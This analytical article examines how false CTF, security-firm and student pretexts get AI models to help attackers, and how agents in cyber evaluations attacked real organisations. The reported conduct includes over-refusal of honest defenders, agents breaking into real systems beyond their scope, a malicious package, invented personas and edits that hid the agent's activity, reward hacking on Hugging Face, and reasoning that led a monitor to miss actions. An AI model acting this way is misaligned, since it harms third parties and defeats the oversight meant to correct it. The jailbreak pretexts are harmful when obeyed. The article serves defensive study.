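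The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were using it for defensive testing. They also had a system that split each attack into small technical tasks, so that each piece Claude saw looked reasonable in isolation. Anthropic calls the false identity the key to getting Claude to take part. But the group used both methods together, so it is impossible to tell how well the false identity would have worked alone.

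Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to exploiting it. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

Attackers who falsely claim to work for a security firm admit that the target is a real organisation, but give a reason why the attack is allowed. With a false CTF claim, they deny that any real organisation is at risk, which becomes hard to believe once an agent is moving through a bank's network. A claim to be a professional tester also leaves more to ask about, since a genuine tester should have a client, a contract and a list of permitted systems. GTG-1002 had none of these, but Anthropic's account contains no sign that anybody demanded them before the attacks began.

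Attackers have used student identities in a similar way. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, an Iranian state-sponsored group met refusals while using Gemini to develop malware, so it posed as a student working on a final university project or as the author of an academic article. The student claim resembles a CTF claim because people also do CTFs to learn. If a company became stricter about CTF claims but still trusted claims about coursework, attackers could use those to get help in much the same way.

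In both cases, the attackers' behaviour exposed them. GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests, several per second at its peak, and the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. Neither company reports catching the attackers by disproving their stories.

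Anthropic spent ten days mapping the GTG-1002 operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Claude had already helped with real intrusions before Anthropic took these steps. Monitoring can shorten an attack that starts with a false claim, but a quiet attacker who wants a single exploit would produce much less activity to detect.

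### What the cases can't show

The four CTF cases differ in how directly they link the claim to the help.

| Case | Did the investigators see the requests? | Did a refusal come before the claim? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China-nexus actor using Gemini | Yes | Yes | Advice that could help exploit a compromised system |
| Hacktron using Claude Opus 5 | Yes, they wrote them | Yes | A working exploit, later used on OpenAI's forum |
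| Labels in attack traffic | No | Unknown | Attacks on several applications, with code that a model probably wrote |
| Live camera services | Yes | None reported | Access to recordings, and tools for capturing them |

Only the first two accounts show a refusal followed by help, and neither describes anyone repeating the original request without the claim. Models can answer the same request differently, so a second attempt might sometimes have succeeded without the claim. The simplest explanation is still that the claim worked, particularly for the actor that kept using it with Gemini. But claims of permission don't always help. In the tests on requests from student network defenders, they made refusals more common.

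The collections also leave out nearly everyone whose CTF claims are true, because investigators at AI companies search for attackers and write about the ones they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A student who got help with a CTF challenge would not appear in such a report.

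Anthropic has also published an analysis of a larger collection, with 13,873 observations, all of malicious activity. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the observations came from 832 accounts the company had banned, and that 67.3% of those accounts had used AI to write malware. Because this figure covers only banned accounts, it still doesn't show what proportion of all the people who ask about malware are attackers.

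The same problem applies to CTF claims. Suppose investigators had confirmed 100 false ones. If users had made 200 claims in that period, half would be false. If they had made a million, the confirmed false claims would be one in 10,000. With the $10 benefit and one-tenth share used earlier, a model could risk about $100 of harm in the first situation and about $1 million in the second. Nobody has reported the total number of claims, so the published cases are compatible with either situation.

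A count among banned accounts would still be useful. If an AI company found that 20% of the attackers it banned had made a CTF claim, it could use that as an estimate of the likelihood ratio's denominator. To calculate the ratio, it would also need the percentage of genuine players who make the claim. The estimate would apply only to attackers the company had caught, and those who make convincing claims may be harder to catch.

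The cases also don't show how often a CTF claim fails. An attacker who makes the claim, is refused again and gives up leaves no intrusion to investigate. Clark could find only programs that somebody had managed to build and run, and Cisco Talos could read only logs that people had carelessly left exposed. These gaps make the claim look more successful than it is. But the cases also leave out attackers who got help and were never noticed, which makes successful claims look rarer than they are. The cases are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

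Success against one model is also weak evidence about the next. Google changed Gemini after its case, and the Talos logs come from several services whose safeguards have probably changed too. Outsiders can't rerun the original conversations, and in the most important cases only Google or Anthropic has them.

An AI company could get better figures by randomly sampling all conversations in which users make CTF claims, including those that ended in a refusal. Reviewers could then check the rest of each account for contradictions, such as the address of a company unconnected to a contest. They would miss false claims from users who had revealed nothing else, so they would probably underestimate the share of false claims. But the refusal rate would be easy to count, and it would show for the first time how much honest players lose when a model becomes more suspicious.

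## Whether models can tell a genuine CTF from a false or mistaken one

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, the March 2026 study of student network defenders, gives the closest estimate of how often models refuse honest users. Researchers at the data and testing company Scale AI analysed 2,390 conversations, each with one request and one answer. The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all released in 2024. All the requests came from a sanctioned contest, so every refusal denied help to someone who had permission. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%.

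The true refusal rates are probably lower. The researchers identified refusals with a program that searched each answer for set phrases, such as an apology followed by a statement that the model can't help. The program also counted warnings about misuse as refusals, though these can appear in a helpful answer. When three of the researchers read 200 answers, they labelled 35% as refusals, while the program labelled 50%. Both figures are far above 12.2%, so the sample must have contained an unusually large share of refusals.

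### Honest claims and refusals

The researchers also searched the requests for 11 terms suggesting that the user had permission, including "CTF", "authorized", "blue team" (the defending side) and vaguer ones such as "our network". Models refused 21.8% of requests that contained one of these terms and 11.6% of those that didn't. Among requests with a word associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0% of those with an authorisation term and 28.7% of those without.

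The 50% figure is based on very few requests. The published percentages imply that about 120 requests contained an attack-related word, and about ten of those also had an authorisation term. Five refusals out of ten is consistent with a true refusal rate from about 19% to 81%.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the claim from the effect of the kind of request it appears in. A student who wants a password-guessing tool may mention permission because they expect an objection, while one who wants help reading a log has no reason to mention it. If the model refuses to provide the tool, it could be because of the tool rather than the claim.

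To address this, the researchers had a model rewrite requests to remove the authorisation terms and keep the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, but they rewrote only requests that models had already refused, so the rate could only fall. Models can answer the same words differently on a second attempt, so some of these refusals might have disappeared without rewriting. The researchers didn't resubmit the unchanged requests to check this, and they didn't test adding a claim to a request that a model had answered. In the one rewrite printed in full, a competition try-out became a cybersecurity challenge, which is still very close to a CTF claim, and the model answered it.

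Another result suggests that the claim mattered less than the rest of the message. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which requests models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only whether a request contained attack-related words or authorisation terms scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones overall, whatever the student said about permission.

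The researchers offer two hypotheses for the higher refusal rate. An explanation may make a model notice that a request is sensitive, or models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them. Both are plausible, but the study doesn't test either. It also can't isolate the effect of a CTF claim, because it counts "CTF" together with the other ten terms.

### Why the claim seems to help attackers

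In Google's account of Gemini, Hacktron's account of Claude Opus 5 and the logs Cisco Talos collected, models helped after someone mentioned a contest. This appears at first to contradict the student study.

The models may explain some of the difference. The study used models from 2024, while the attackers' cases date from late 2025 and 2026, and companies have changed their safety training several times since 2024. But the study doesn't break down the authorisation result by model, so it's unclear whether its three models reacted to the claims in the same way.

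Many of the attackers were also using agents. An agent that accepts a task may take hundreds of steps without anyone raising the question of permission again, whereas the study recorded only one answer to each request. In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, people encountered refusals that autonomous agents using the same models did not. The use of agents can't be the whole explanation, though, because the actor in Google's case got help by asking Gemini for information.

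Attackers can also repeat a refused request. Suppose a claim raised the chance of refusal to 50%. Someone who made the same request three times, with independent results, would still get at least one answer 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Investigators who later found the successful attempt might conclude that the claim had worked, when the attacker had succeeded mainly by repeating the request.

The most convincing explanation is that the students and the attackers started from different positions. Models answered about 88% of the students' requests that made no CTF claim, so adding one could lower that rate much more than raise it. In the clearest cases, the attackers made the claim only after a refusal, when they had little to lose. A CTF claim could therefore make an ordinary request look slightly suspicious and a refused request look slightly more acceptable. Researchers could test this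 by sending current models the same defensive tasks and exploit requests with and without the claim, several times each.

A CTF claim can have opposite effects within one company's products. In September 2026, Anthropic tested its safeguards on three records of Claude attacking real systems during CTF exercises. The cyber classifiers for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 all reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive CTF. Claude Code's automatic mode uses a different classifier, which reviews an agent's actions before they run. In one record, it would have blocked only 7% of the actions. Anthropic thinks this may be because the session looked so much like a normal CTF, and the classifier is instructed not to block intended CTF activity.

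### Real systems that models treated as part of the contest

Those records come from exercises in which nobody was lying about the CTF. The testers had set up a genuine challenge with a fictional target, but they wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but it isn't the rate at which Claude mistakes a real system for a practice one, because Claude may never have encountered a real system in most of the runs.

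| Model | How it reached a real target | How it interpreted the signs | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company's web address matched the fictional company's name | It recognised the system as real in every run, and in two runs reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise | It took passwords and reached a database, and no run stopped because the system was real |
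| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software | It decided that genuine security certificates and the 2026 date were signs of a staged environment | The package ran on 15 outside systems, and Claude used one company's leaked credentials |
| An internal research model (one run) | It couldn't reach its assigned target and searched for others | It treated the hosts it found as simulated, then noticed that one was in an unrelated cloud account | It broke into one company's application before it stopped |

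Mythos 5 nearly reached the right answer early on. It wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an unacceptable attack, but then argued that the internet was simulated. When automated scanners began installing the package, it described them as scripted parts of the exercise. Publishing the package had required an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. Mythos 5 tried to find the money for a phone number and failed. Few contest organisers would build all these steps into a challenge, and Anthropic thinks a human player would probably have realised that this was no longer just a test.

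Testers deliberately put realistic details into simulated networks, so such details aren't clear evidence that a target is real. In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and that Claude's mistaken belief was arguably reasonable.

The faulty environments came from Irregular, the testing company behind the refusal framework discussed earlier. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the confusion over the company name to an exercise that tested whether a model could help a dishonest employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented company name doesn't belong to anyone, but they missed a little-known website. The instructions gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses where it should find its target, and most runs kept to those addresses. In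 a handful, models belonging to several of Irregular's customers attacked the real website instead, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

Irregular doesn't think this reveals anything notable about any particular model, because the website was so poorly protected that most leading models could break into it. That is a fair point about hacking ability, but it doesn't explain why a model given internal addresses attacked something else. Irregular is also paid by the companies whose models did this, which gives it a reason not to criticise the models. Anthropic says none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. Giving the target's address doesn't rule out attacking other systems, and the models seem to have taken the lack of a limit as permission.

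### What the models appeared to know

Anthropic revised its July account in September. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's machine. That brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other incidents as serious. The company also withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

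Instead it describes two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to finish the task even when this could do harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the assessment as a case of a model believing false information about its environment. Anthropic's tests make this reading hard to accept for Mythos 5.

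In one test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces likely to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but rarely did so while pursuing the flag.

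Part of the problem may have been that Mythos 5 never let the evidence accumulate. Suppose a model starts out 10,000 to 1 confident that it is in a simulation, and each new sign is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After four independent signs, the odds are even. After six, they are 100 to 1 in favour of the real internet. A model that explains away each sign and returns to its original confidence will never reach that point. These numbers are invented, and real signs aren't fully independent because a good simulation imitates many of them together. But Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions and had plenty of chances to reconsider.

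Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence, to see what would make the models stop.

| Model | What the researchers added | Replays in which it kept acting outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | None by the same route, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
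| Opus 4.7, facing the real company | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | None |

The technical signs made Mythos 5 more likely to say that the target might be real (from about 11% of replays to 88%), but it carried on just as often. A model's statement that it has noticed the danger is therefore weak evidence that it will stop.

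Opus 4.7 had a different problem, since it usually recognised that the company was real. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that it had no authorisation. Unprompted, it raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

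Reminders also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a message telling it to keep to the systems named in its task, but in only 40% when it had taken three steps since that message. This is worrying for anyone who relies on a rule given at the start of a session, because the Claude runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

The most encouraging result in July came from the internal research model, which stopped without being told to. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, allowing up to ten further actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

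These experiments are limited because Anthropic was investigating its own models and used other AI models to classify most of the answers. The replays also begin partway through a session, after the model has already misbehaved, which may make it more likely to continue. Tools that try to read a model's internal state gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. The comparisons between edited and unedited versions are more reliable than any single percentage, and they consistently indicate that the models weighed evidence badly when accepting it would have kept them from getting the flag.

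Newer models do better, though it's hard to say by how much. Anthropic built simulated CTF tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Those two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Because of that, and because another AI model was trying to draw out bad behaviour, these percentages can't be applied to real systems.

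A model's confident explanation can also mislead the system that supervises it. One of Anthropic's internal monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

### When the internet access was deliberate

A false statement about internet access can't explain the events at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in late July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 live internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. The 19 events mentioned earlier, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, came from ten of these runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17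 of the events, and the other two, involving GPT-5.6 Sol, came from a single run.

That means Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort, so the percentage is weak evidence of how a fresh agent would behave.

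In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. These edits don't prove that the agent knew it was deceiving a real person. An agent that thought the maintainer was simulated would have little reason to hide its actions, unless it expected the simulated maintainer to react realistically, in which case it might do the same.

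AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that it was taking real action, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, and calls the picture so far "mixed". It also found that some of the instructions were faulty and led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. The faulty instructions can't fully explain the behavior, because agents in other runs behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

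In the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI's technical report confirms that the agents were looking for answers to their test, so they hadn't mistaken the company for the program they were supposed to exploit. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. The report describes the agents' goal rather than their beliefs, but looking for answers on Hugging Face makes most sense if they thought it was the real site. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. Better recognition of genuine CTFs would not have prevented the intrusion, because the test was genuine and the agents were cheating at it.

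### Why a CTF claim might carry so much weight

One hypothesis is that models learn to trust the CTF setting from CTF material. Developers train models on web text that includes many CTF write-ups, and *Feyospace-v1* shows that people also turn thousands of challenges into training environments. In nearly all of this material, the player is allowed to attack the target and eventually finds the flag. Players have little reason to write about stopping because a server belonged to somebody else. A model could learn from this that it may attack anything it can reach during a CTF, and that it should search more widely if it hasn't found the flag.

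Opus 4.7's reasoning fits this hypothesis well. It treated the real company as part of the contest because it could reach the company's website from the exercise network and the name matched. But other causes could have produced a similar pattern. Anthropic searched its training for causes of biased reasoning and found no definitive one. It reports no comparison between models with more and less CTF training, which is needed to test the hypothesis.

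Another possibility is that models have learned to expect simulations of every kind. Much of their training takes place in imitation websites and applications, where a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct. Anthropic suggests that this could bias models towards the same conclusion whenever they are unsure. It found cases in training where Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts, including paying with a colleague's card, on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Such cases made up about 0.025% of training episodes and became rarer as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded them.

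The best experimental evidence concerns a model's willingness to give up. Anthropic built training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because staff found the model more usable without them. The company now considers this a mistake. It later trained a copy of the model from midway through training on a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The scores come from an AI grader and 12 artificial scenarios, but unlike the evidence for the other explanations, the comparison involves a deliberate change in training.

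This result suggests that the word "CTF" may matter less than it seems. Anthropic also gave its models ordinary software and data tasks that they couldn't finish without breaking out of a simulated sandbox. These tasks involved no contest, but Mythos 5 still tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs. A CTF may give a model both a strong reason to keep going and an excuse for doing so.

The source of the claim probably matters too. In the incidents at Anthropic, the people running the model told it there was no internet, and a model normally has good reason to believe what they say about its surroundings. An anonymous user who mentions a CTF in a chat has less authority. The incidents may therefore overstate how much a model would trust such a user, although in the Talos logs an assistant acted on live services thousands of times after a false claim.

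### What an agent can check

A model in an ordinary chat depends mostly on what the user supplies, even if it can search the web. An agent connected to the target can gather more evidence itself.

| Check | Can a chat model do it? | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the target's address with the list of permitted systems | Only from what the user supplies | Whether the agent has strayed from its task | A dishonest user writes the list |
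| Examine the site's live certificate and registration | Public records only, with web search | Who seems to control the system, and for how long | A real owner may have authorised the test |
| See where the system is hosted and what surrounds it | No | Signs of an unrelated company or its customers | The agent may have to intrude to find out |
| Read access notices on the target | Only if the user copies them | Whether the owner prohibits the work | Many real systems display none |
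| Compare replies with those of a known real service | No | Whether the agent is on the open internet | Unusual network set-ups can distort the replies |

An agent still has to interpret the results correctly. After the internal research model lost its target, it used about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether it was on the real internet. It found that a security certificate exactly matched the genuine, publicly listed one. But a familiar public file store seemed to be missing and one reply came back suspiciously fast, so it concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Jones and colleagues found a related weakness in the agents they tested, which inspected realistic websites but seldom refused to attack them.

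It may be better for a model to check first whether it has permission to attack a target, rather than whether the target is real. Entrants in V8CTF attack real software with permission, and a simulated company could be outside the limits of an exercise. Opus 4.7 ignored evidence that the company was real but mostly respected a notice that access was forbidden. An agent that compared every new address with a written list of permitted systems could have avoided attacking the company without working out whether it was in a simulation. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly explained the scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

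A scope list works well against honest mistakes, because the testers want the agent to stay inside it. It does nothing against an attacker who puts a victim's address on the list and calls it a CTF server. To catch this deception, an agent needs evidence from the target itself, such as another company's name, real customers' accounts or a notice from the owner. It has to look for that evidence before it attacks, since an agent that discovers real customers by reading their records has already done some of the harm. Public pages and registration records are safer places to start, though a private server may reveal little from the outside.

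An agent that finds such evidence also needs a way to stop. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's session and told the model it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model ended the task every time, within four turns of losing its target. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 recognised that its task was impossible and tried to abandon it eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the session running.
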